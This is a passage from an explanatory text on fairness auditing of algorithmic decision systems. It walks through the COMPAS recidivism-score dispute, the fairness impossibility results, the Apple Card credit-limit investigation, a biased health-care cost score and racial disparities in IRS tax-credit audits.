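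The tester must still correct for the number of groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. The tester ranks the groups from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing is wrong. With 26 groups and a 5% limit on false alarms, the cutoff is 0.05/26, or about 0.002, for the smallest *p*-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The tester finds the last group in the ranking whose *p*-value is below its cutoff, then flags that group and every group ranked before it.

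No test can give convincing evidence of discrimination against a very small group. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all three members of a group of three one time in eight by chance, so even that result would not be convincing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) charts the rejection rate that a group of each size would need for the evidence to be convincing.

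Correcting for false alarms also means missing more real faults. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares how methods balance these two risks in a simulation that divides 1,000 cases among 26 groups, or about 38 per group. In a real audit with groups of that size and a normal error rate of 10%, a group tested on its own would be flagged at 8 errors. After the correction, it would need 11 errors, a rate of 29%, if no other group had an unusually high error rate. A group with twice the normal error rate would usually go undetected. It makes sense, then, to treat the result of a search as provisional and to collect new cases from the suspect group before deciding either way.

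## When fairness measures disagree or a complaint is not confirmed

People agree on what a right answer is in face analysis and speech recognition, and few would defend giving one group more wrong answers than another. In other fields, a tester can find a large, real disparity and still not know whether it is a fault. In a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, both sides calculated correctly from the same records and reached opposite conclusions. Apple Card customers complained of sex discrimination, but a regulator that examined the bank's data did not find it.

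### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The defendant answers a questionnaire, usually within a day or so of entering jail, and software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

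ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested in 2016 whether the scores were biased against Black defendants. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75% of the 400 matches they checked were wrong. They counted a defendant as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They merged the medium and high categories into "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in both than in low scores.

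| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people who were, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label. The disparity remained when ProPublica used a stricter threshold and counted only the "high" category, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

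### The developer's reply

Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the charge of bias, according to Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence relies on the positive predictive value, in the last row of the table, which is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the condition. This value was similar for both groups, a property called predictive parity, so a judge could read a higher-risk label in roughly the same way whatever the defendant's race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They checked calibration, which concerns every score and not just one threshold, and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

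ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same wrongly flagged defendants by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, which gives 45%. Northpointe's approach divides them by the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk label, which gives 37%. For white defendants, the 349 wrongly flagged are 23% of those with no new arrest and 41% of those with a higher-risk label, so the error rate under Northpointe's approach is slightly higher for white defendants. The two calculations are easy to confuse. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica mistakenly described its own 45% and 23% as shares of the higher-risk defendants.

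### An error in ProPublica's data

Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) reported a mistake that neither side had noticed. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so they did not cover a full two years for anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This wrongly added 998 recidivists and raised the calculated two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

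The tables by race in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* show which results depended on the mistake.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rate does not change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. The false negative rate barely changes, because the extra recidivists had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

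Northpointe's defence becomes a little weaker. About half the people with a higher-risk label had no new arrest, and the gap in predictive value grows from four points to six, which is more than chance would easily explain. But closing that gap would not help Black defendants, because it would require raising the score threshold for white defendants or lowering it for Black defendants, and either would widen the disparity in false positives. The mistake also spread to many fairness studies that used ProPublica's file, usually without checking it.

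### Why the two measures conflict

Could Northpointe have kept predictive parity and equalised the error rates as well? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it could not, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no label:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome (in this case a new arrest). PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

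The identity follows from counting the flagged people in two ways. A share *p* of the group will have a new arrest, and the score catches 1 − FNR of them, so the correct flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, will have no new arrest, so the wrong flags make up (1 − *p*)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Hence

(1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

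and dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives the identity.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people will have a new arrest, and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the score also flags 200 of the 500 people who will not have a new arrest, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, the score flags 180 of the 300 people who will have a new arrest and 120 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of about 17%. The PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, but people who will not have a new arrest are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

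The same arithmetic shows how much of the COMPAS disparity was unavoidable. If the label's predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, the base rates in ProPublica's file would still have given Black defendants a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants.

Giving judges a probability instead of applying a threshold does not resolve the conflict between fairness measures either, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved. The proof sets three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, people who will have the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who will not.

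Let *y* be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and *x* the average score of those who will not. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Rearranged, this is

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

With base rates of 50% and 30%, *x* would have to equal both 1 − *y* and 0.43 × (1 − *y*). This is possible only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the score is never wrong. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the score, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by intuition.

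### When the conflict disappears

Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it, because a developer can still build a bad score. For a yes-or-no label, there is another exception. If the label wrongly flags nobody, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses many people.

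The closer a model's predictions are to perfect, the smaller the gap in false positive rates between the groups. In the worked example, raising the PPV to 0.9 and cutting the FNR to 0.1 would lower the false positive rates to 10% and about 4%, narrowing the gap from 23 points to 6. COMPAS is much less accurate, at around 65%.

A developer can also give up one of the measures. Chouldechova considers keeping predictive parity and equalising only the false positive rates. COMPAS would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity and equalise both kinds of error. If Black defendants had had the white error rates, about 70% of those labelled high-risk would have been rearrested, against 59% of white defendants with the same label. White defendants could then complain that the label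 was less reliable for them. Equalising both error rates might also require a separate threshold for each race, which risks being disparate treatment.

### Reasons for preferring each measure

The main argument for calibration is that without it, a judge who knew that a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another would have a reason to treat people with that score differently because of their race. Calibration is also a long-established standard in educational and psychological testing.

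Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. In the worked example, a score that gave everyone in the first group 50% and everyone in the second 30% would be perfectly calibrated, even though it used only group membership. With a threshold of 40%, it would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

The argument for equal error rates is that someone who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher score than a similar person of another race. Chouldechova calculates how this disparity could affect punishment. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in punishment between people in the two groups who will not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a penalty of 12 months in jail and ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than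 white defendants who would not be.

But a false positive rate also depends on whom the police arrest. If they arrested another 1,000 Black people on trivial charges and COMPAS correctly rated them all low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, though nobody would be better off.

The weight each measure deserves depends on what a high score does to people. If a high score can keep them in jail, false positives matter most. Some courts instead use risk scores to choose people for help. If Broward County had done that, the score would have harmed the people it missed, and by ProPublica's figures white defendants would have had the stronger complaint because it missed them more often.

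The county used the score to decide on pretrial detention, so ProPublica's measure seems more relevant. But Northpointe could not necessarily have fixed the score, because any score with similar accuracy and predictive parity would have had much the same problem. The court may instead have to change how it responds to a high score, for example by ordering supervised release, which harms a wrongly flagged person less than jail does.

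Adding more measures to the test would not establish that the system is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify an algorithm as fair.

### Arrests are not crimes

The discussion so far has taken the base rates as given, but they measure arrests rather than reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the "no new arrest" rows may have reoffended without getting caught.

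This matters most if the police catch one group more often than another. Suppose 60% of each group reoffends, and police arrest five-sixths of the reoffenders in the first group but only half of those in the second. The arrest rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the worked example, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. The mathematical conflict therefore arises for a score that predicts arrest but not for one that predicts crime itself. The arrest score can be perfectly calibrated and still reflect unequal policing.

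Nobody knows how far this explains the Broward figures, because there is no reliable record of who commits crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the same problem to the claim that fairness repairs endanger the public by making predictions less accurate. Critics who make this claim measure accuracy against arrests. If the arrests are biased, a repaired model can score lower on that measure without getting any worse at predicting crime. A measured loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a repair makes predictions of crime worse, though it may still do so.

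### Newer analyses of the COMPAS data

Another way to find a fault is to check whether Black defendants get higher scores than similar white defendants. ProPublica found that they were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk label after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* disputes this kind of result. Its attempt to reconstruct parts of the secret formula suggests that scores depend on age in a more complicated way than people had assumed, and need not depend on race once age is handled properly.

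Cofone and Khern-am-nuai re-examined the question using three methods designed to isolate the effect of race. The first gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, so that the Black and non-Black groups have, for instance, the same mix of ages. The second discards people who have no close match in the other group. The third uses many decision trees to sort people into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. Under all three methods, Black defendants' scores were higher than those of otherwise similar non-Black defendants, by 12% to 19%.

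The agreement between the three methods is only partly reassuring, because each can adjust only for what is in the data. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions, and ProPublica's file does not contain the answers. Some of the 12% to 19% could come from differences in those answers. The scores would still be unfair if the answers are proxies for race, as they may be, but the fault would then lie in the choice of questions.

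Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, tested the developer's side of the argument by checking whether defendants with the same risk label had new arrests at the same rate regardless of race. They followed 8,690 defendants for up to 39 months after release. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the race labels within each risk group 2,000 times and compared the largest gap at any date with the largest gaps in the shuffled data. They found no significant difference in the medium and high groups. In the low-risk group, 23% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants had a new arrest. That gap became detectable after about nine months and remained when they compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale.

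Calibration was also imperfect, and the result of an audit depends on the follow-up period. The score would have passed an audit that stopped at six months. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap, though they allow that uneven policing could contribute.

These results are compatible with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's, even though one set suggests that Black defendants' scores were too high and the other that some were too low. Black defendants may get higher scores than white defendants with similar records and also have more arrests than white defendants with the same score. If heavier policing produces the extra arrests, raising Black defendants' scores to restore calibration would make the injustice worse. If the extra arrests come from real differences in reoffending, the case for raising the scores is stronger, but so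 is the case for offering these defendants more help.

Rare outcomes make any such score less reliable. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS's separate score for violent crime and reports false positive rates of 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants. In the Broward data, 17.3% of all people had a new violent arrest, compared with 47% of those the score flagged. Barenstein notes that ProPublica's file on violent crime has the same cutoff error, so 17.3% may well be too high. Before trial, usually only 2% to 5% of people are arrested for a new violent felony. At a rate of 3%, the same score would have a predictive value of 12%, and a court would have to detain eight or nine people to prevent one offence. Even if the score had that same predictive value for every group, it would be wrong about 88% of the people it flagged in each.

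### The Apple Card complaints

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute accepted that the disparity existed, but the Apple Card dispute was about whether there was any disparity between comparable people.

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and the bank decided who got credit and how much. That November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score, according to DP Tribune's *New York’s Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn’t violate fair lending laws*. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's although they had no separate accounts or assets, a complaint quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. Customer service staff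 could not explain Hansson's case. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated and published its conclusions in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and had the bank explain its decision in each case reported to the department. It also ran a regression on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. A regression estimates how much each factor, such as income or debt, contributes to an outcome, so it can show whether sex makes a difference between people who are alike in the other factors.

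The department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could explain each disputed decision by factors such as credit scores, income, existing debt and missed payments. Couples who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit files, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

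A husband and wife are not a true paired test for sex discrimination, because they differ in more than sex. Many couples share a credit card by making one partner an authorised user on the other's account. The Apple Card did not allow this, so each partner had to apply alone and the bank judged each on their own file, which made their other differences more visible.

### What the regression could and could not find

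With so many applicants, a regression should detect even a fairly small average penalty for women whose files matched men's. It could detect one even if the model never saw anyone's sex, because a proxy such as shopping habits would leave a difference between men and women that the financial factors did not explain.

The regression could not detect a disadvantage that came through the financial factors it held constant. Suppose the bank gives a limit of $10,000 to people named on a mortgage and $2,000 to everyone else, and that 80% of husbands but only 30% of wives are named on one. The average limit is $8,400 for husbands and $4,400 for wives. A regression that holds mortgages constant shows no difference between the sexes, because men and women with mortgages get the same limit, and so do men and women without them.

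The department wrote that income, assets and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and sex discrimination, so a lender that uses them lawfully can still perpetuate the effects of that discrimination. Its finding concerned whether the bank had broken the law, and it said that unequal access to credit remained a systemic problem.

The published report also gives outsiders little to check. It does not list the variables in the regression, give margins of error, or explain how the department determined each applicant's sex, which lenders may not consider. It omits the average limits for women and men before adjustment, so readers cannot tell whether there was an overall gap for the bank to justify. The data covered only New York, which does not have community property rules. The Hanssons, whose complaint started the investigation, lived in a state that does, so they were probably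 not in the regression.

Both accounts can be accurate. The women got much lower limits than husbands with whom they shared their money, and the bank may well have treated them as it would have treated men with the same files. The faults the department found were in the service around the model. The bank had made customers wait six months before they could appeal a credit limit, and federal law required it to give reasons only when it refused credit. It dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints, and the card's website now explains which factors count.

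The regression doesn't show whether each of those factors belongs in the model. If a couple pays a mortgage from a joint account but only one partner is named on the mortgage, the payments may predict both partners' reliability equally well. The bank could test this by checking whether the unnamed partners repay their cards as reliably as the named ones. If they do, ignoring the shared payments puts many wives at a disadvantage without improving the predictions, and would be hard for the bank to justify.

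## Predicting the wrong quantity in health care and tax audits

Nobody can check how far the arrests that COMPAS predicts misrepresent crime, but in health care, researchers could compare the target variable with a better record. They studied a score that hospitals used to identify patients who were ill, but that predicted what a patient's care would cost. They found that it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients and still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

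### A score for choosing who gets extra care

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

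The tool predicts the total cost of each patient's care in the next year from a year of their insurance claims. The data include age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the programme. For other patients in the top 45%, it prompted the primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

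Cost was a reasonable choice because sick people generally cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and saving money is one of the programme's purposes. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

The researchers had the scores, inputs, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. They also knew what the model was trained to predict, which outside testers rarely know.

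### Equal need, unequal cost

An invented example shows how the fault arises. Two groups of 100 patients have exactly the same illnesses. The health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A but only $1,200 on those in group B, who find it harder to get to a doctor.

| | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
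| Five conditions | 20 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Three conditions | 30 | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| One condition | 50 | $2,000 | $1,200 |

Suppose a model predicts all these costs perfectly, and the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. It will take 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. Testing the cost predictions separately for each group would reveal no errors, and more training data would not help.

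Comparing people with the same score reveals the fault. At a score of $6,000, patients in group A have three conditions and patients in group B have five. If the same 70 places went to the sickest people, all 40 patients with five conditions would get in. A lottery among the 60 with three conditions would fill the other 30 places, and each group would get about 35 places in total.

### The test for a wrong target variable

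The tester first names the outcome users would ideally want to know. For a care programme, this is how much each patient would benefit, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score against illness.

Next, the tester needs a measurement of that outcome other than the target variable. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before anyone uses it on patients, sets three conditions. The measurement must not depend on the target variable or the inputs used to construct it, a clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of care, and it must come from outside the model's data. The framework's software prints a warning when a tester makes the common mistake of using the target variable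 itself.

Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the medical records. This count only partly meets the criteria, because the model's inputs included diagnoses from the previous year. They also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which the model did not have.

The tester then compares groups at equal scores. If *H* is health and *R* is the score, the requirement is

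E[*H* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, white]

for every score *r*. This is calibration with illness in place of cost. The hospital's score failed it. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

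The same score was close to calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of those in the top 3%. The software therefore selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate, which was still too low for how ill they were.

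The two findings are consistent because, among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost included the effects of all of these.

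The researchers simulated a programme without the gap in health by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is better read as a measure of the disparity's size than as the result of "remedying this disparity", as the abstract describes it, because the swap uses each patient's actual health, which nobody knows in advance, and never brings in a sick white patient.

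### Retraining on other targets

The last step is to keep the data and training method fixed, change only the target variable, and see who is in the top group. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them on patients held back from training. One of the targets was avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
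|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The change from 14.1% to 26.7% is the best estimate of what a new target could achieve at this hospital. It is much smaller than the simulated change, but it nearly doubles the Black share. However, the patients selected with the new target account for less of the total cost. That may not matter much, because care programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending. Even a hospital that cared only about money would probably do better to predict avoidable cost.

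The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

After the study, the tool's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined health with cost and changed nothing else, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The change was experimental, and they hoped to include it in a later version of the product. The 84% figure may overstate the improvement, because the new target includes health and the researchers again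 judged the result by chronic conditions rather than by a more independent measure, such as blood tests.

Cost can still be the right target for other uses, such as estimating how much money an insurer should set aside for next year's claims. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a spending model can serve actuaries well but be inappropriate for finding people who need care. Whether the target is wrong depends on how the score is used, so a developer cannot test for this fault without knowing what the customer will do with the score.

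### Estimating audit rates without a record of race

A tax authority faces a similar choice of target when it decides whom to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can look for any unpaid tax or for one kind of error. In recent years, at least 40% of its audits of individuals have been of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. The IRS conducts most of these audits by mail, often withholds the refund until the audit is over, and generally disallows the claim if the person does not reply in time.

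*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and asking might not help much. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the study, told Bloomberg Government that response rates plummeted at other agencies that made the question voluntary (*IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*).

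The researchers instead estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. Suppose someone's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common, and the neighbourhood four times as common. The odds become

(12/88) × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3,

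or a probability of about 77%. Multiplying in this way assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities with the race that about 2.5 million North Carolina voters had given when they registered, and found them reasonably accurate.

They used the probabilities to estimate the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap if, among people with the same probability, those who are actually Black are audited more. The other method fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if people with typically Black names and neighbourhoods are audited more regardless of their own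 race, perhaps because they have lower incomes. In the North Carolina data, the first method understated the gap and the second overstated it, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others, according to two estimates. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

### How the audit objective produced the gap

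Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others, and claimants face more audits, but by the study's main calculation this accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Most of the gap arises because Black claimants are audited more often than other claimants. The IRS picked about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited with the Dependent Database, an automated system that does not use race and looks for people who claim refundable credits without qualifying for them.

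To see whether this objective mattered, the researchers needed to know what audits of other people would have found. Ordinary audits cover only returns the IRS has already selected, so the study used nearly 72,000 audits from the random samples that the agency audits for research. The researchers simulated auditing 1.45% of EITC claimants, the actual rate, under different objectives. In the rows marked "actual", they ranked returns by what the research audits had found, as if the IRS could know it beforehand. In the rows marked "predicted", they used a model's predictions instead.

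| Returns chosen by | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

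Changing the objective reverses the disparity because each objective leads to audits of a different kind of misreporting. Auditors rejected a claimed dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The rules on children fit some families badly. For instance, people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. A wrongly claimed child costs the government at most the value of the credits. The tax lost to hidden business income has no such limit, and some people hide so much that they appear poor enough for the EITC. Those who hide the most income are disproportionately non-Black.

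The objective explains only part of the gap in audit rates. Even with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 in practice. Elzayn and colleagues suggest uneven prediction errors as one possible reason for the difference. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details, which makes it harder to confirm that a father qualifies. The alternative, a model that predicts total underreporting, is also imperfect. It would audit non-Black claimants at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants, when the actual amounts would justify only about twice the rate.

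The IRS's target was also less clearly wrong than the one in the hospital case. An official could reasonably argue that stopping payments to people who do not qualify is a goal in its own right. But IRS managers described a broader aim, to select people "based solely on the taxpayers' noncompliance risk", according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). A score that ignores most hidden income does not fit that aim, and Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits.

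Cost is the main practical obstacle. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Selecting returns by total underreporting would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold at the current audit rate. The study estimates that the additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but the IRS would first need the trained staff.

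### What the IRS changed

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That May, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. By September, the agency's own research had broadly confirmed them, and the IRS (2023) told Wyden it would substantially reduce postal audits focused on refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and was piloting two new ways of selecting returns.

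The division that handles these audits did cut them, from 183,607 EITC audits started in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. This spares many people an audit, and it should narrow the overall racial gap because EITC audits were its main source. But the software may still pick Black claimants at three times the rate of others, because halving the number of audits does not by itself change that ratio.

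The pilots come closer to fixing the problem. One would replace the existing rules for judging who qualifies for credits with a machine learning model, so it seems to keep much the same objective. The other follows the study's suggestion more directly by selecting EITC returns based on their business expenses. In May 2025, TIGTA reported that neither pilot had produced results and that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

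*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found a second measurement problem in the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. The IRS uses this rate as its main measure of whether its selection system works. When someone doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as a success. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it could select people who tend not to answer letters rather than people who break the rules. The IRS agreed to calculate the rate without these cases, but as of January 2025 it had only planned to do so.

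Pressure to return to the old objective has grown since then. The improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The IRS has also lost thousands of employees, and it opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024 (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). An agency short of experienced auditors has a reason to prefer the $23 audit. Audits still fall mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026).

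### Substitute targets can be biased too

A measurement that replaces a bad target can also be biased. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) identifies underdiagnosis as a common source of bias in medical data. If Black patients in the hospital study had more undiagnosed illness, the count of chronic conditions understated their need, and a model trained on that count would still rank them too low.

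Blood tests could mislead in the other direction. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were clearly ill, those with results would be sicker on average than Black patients in general. The finding is convincing partly because measurements with such different weaknesses agree. If they had disagreed, it would have been sensible to do as *RISED* recommends and obtain a more independent measure of need before drawing a conclusion.

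How well a substitute measure works can also depend on the place. One chapter of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for identifying people at risk of homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The model predicts whether someone will use homelessness services within 12 months, a target that misses people who sleep in a car or on a friend's sofa instead. Most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, and a 12-month period always includes a winter. The same target would miss many more people in a warmer place.

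A target can be wrong because the decision it is meant to guide affects the recorded outcome. Child-welfare staff who receive a report about a family want to know how likely another report is if they do not investigate. For families they did investigate, the records show what happened after the investigation and any services that followed. A model trained on those records could rate a family as low risk because help had worked. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to care programmes and defines the right target as the cost a patient would have had without enrolling. The distinction probably made little difference in the hospital study, where only 1.3% of the records came from enrolled patients and the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect on the health measures.

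Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could measure but has not, such as a detailed assessment of a patient's needs. A hospital could assess a few hundred randomly chosen patients in person and compare the results with their scores, much as random audits made it possible to test the IRS's objective.

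## Skewed records and proxies in Amazon's hiring tool and Rotterdam's welfare model

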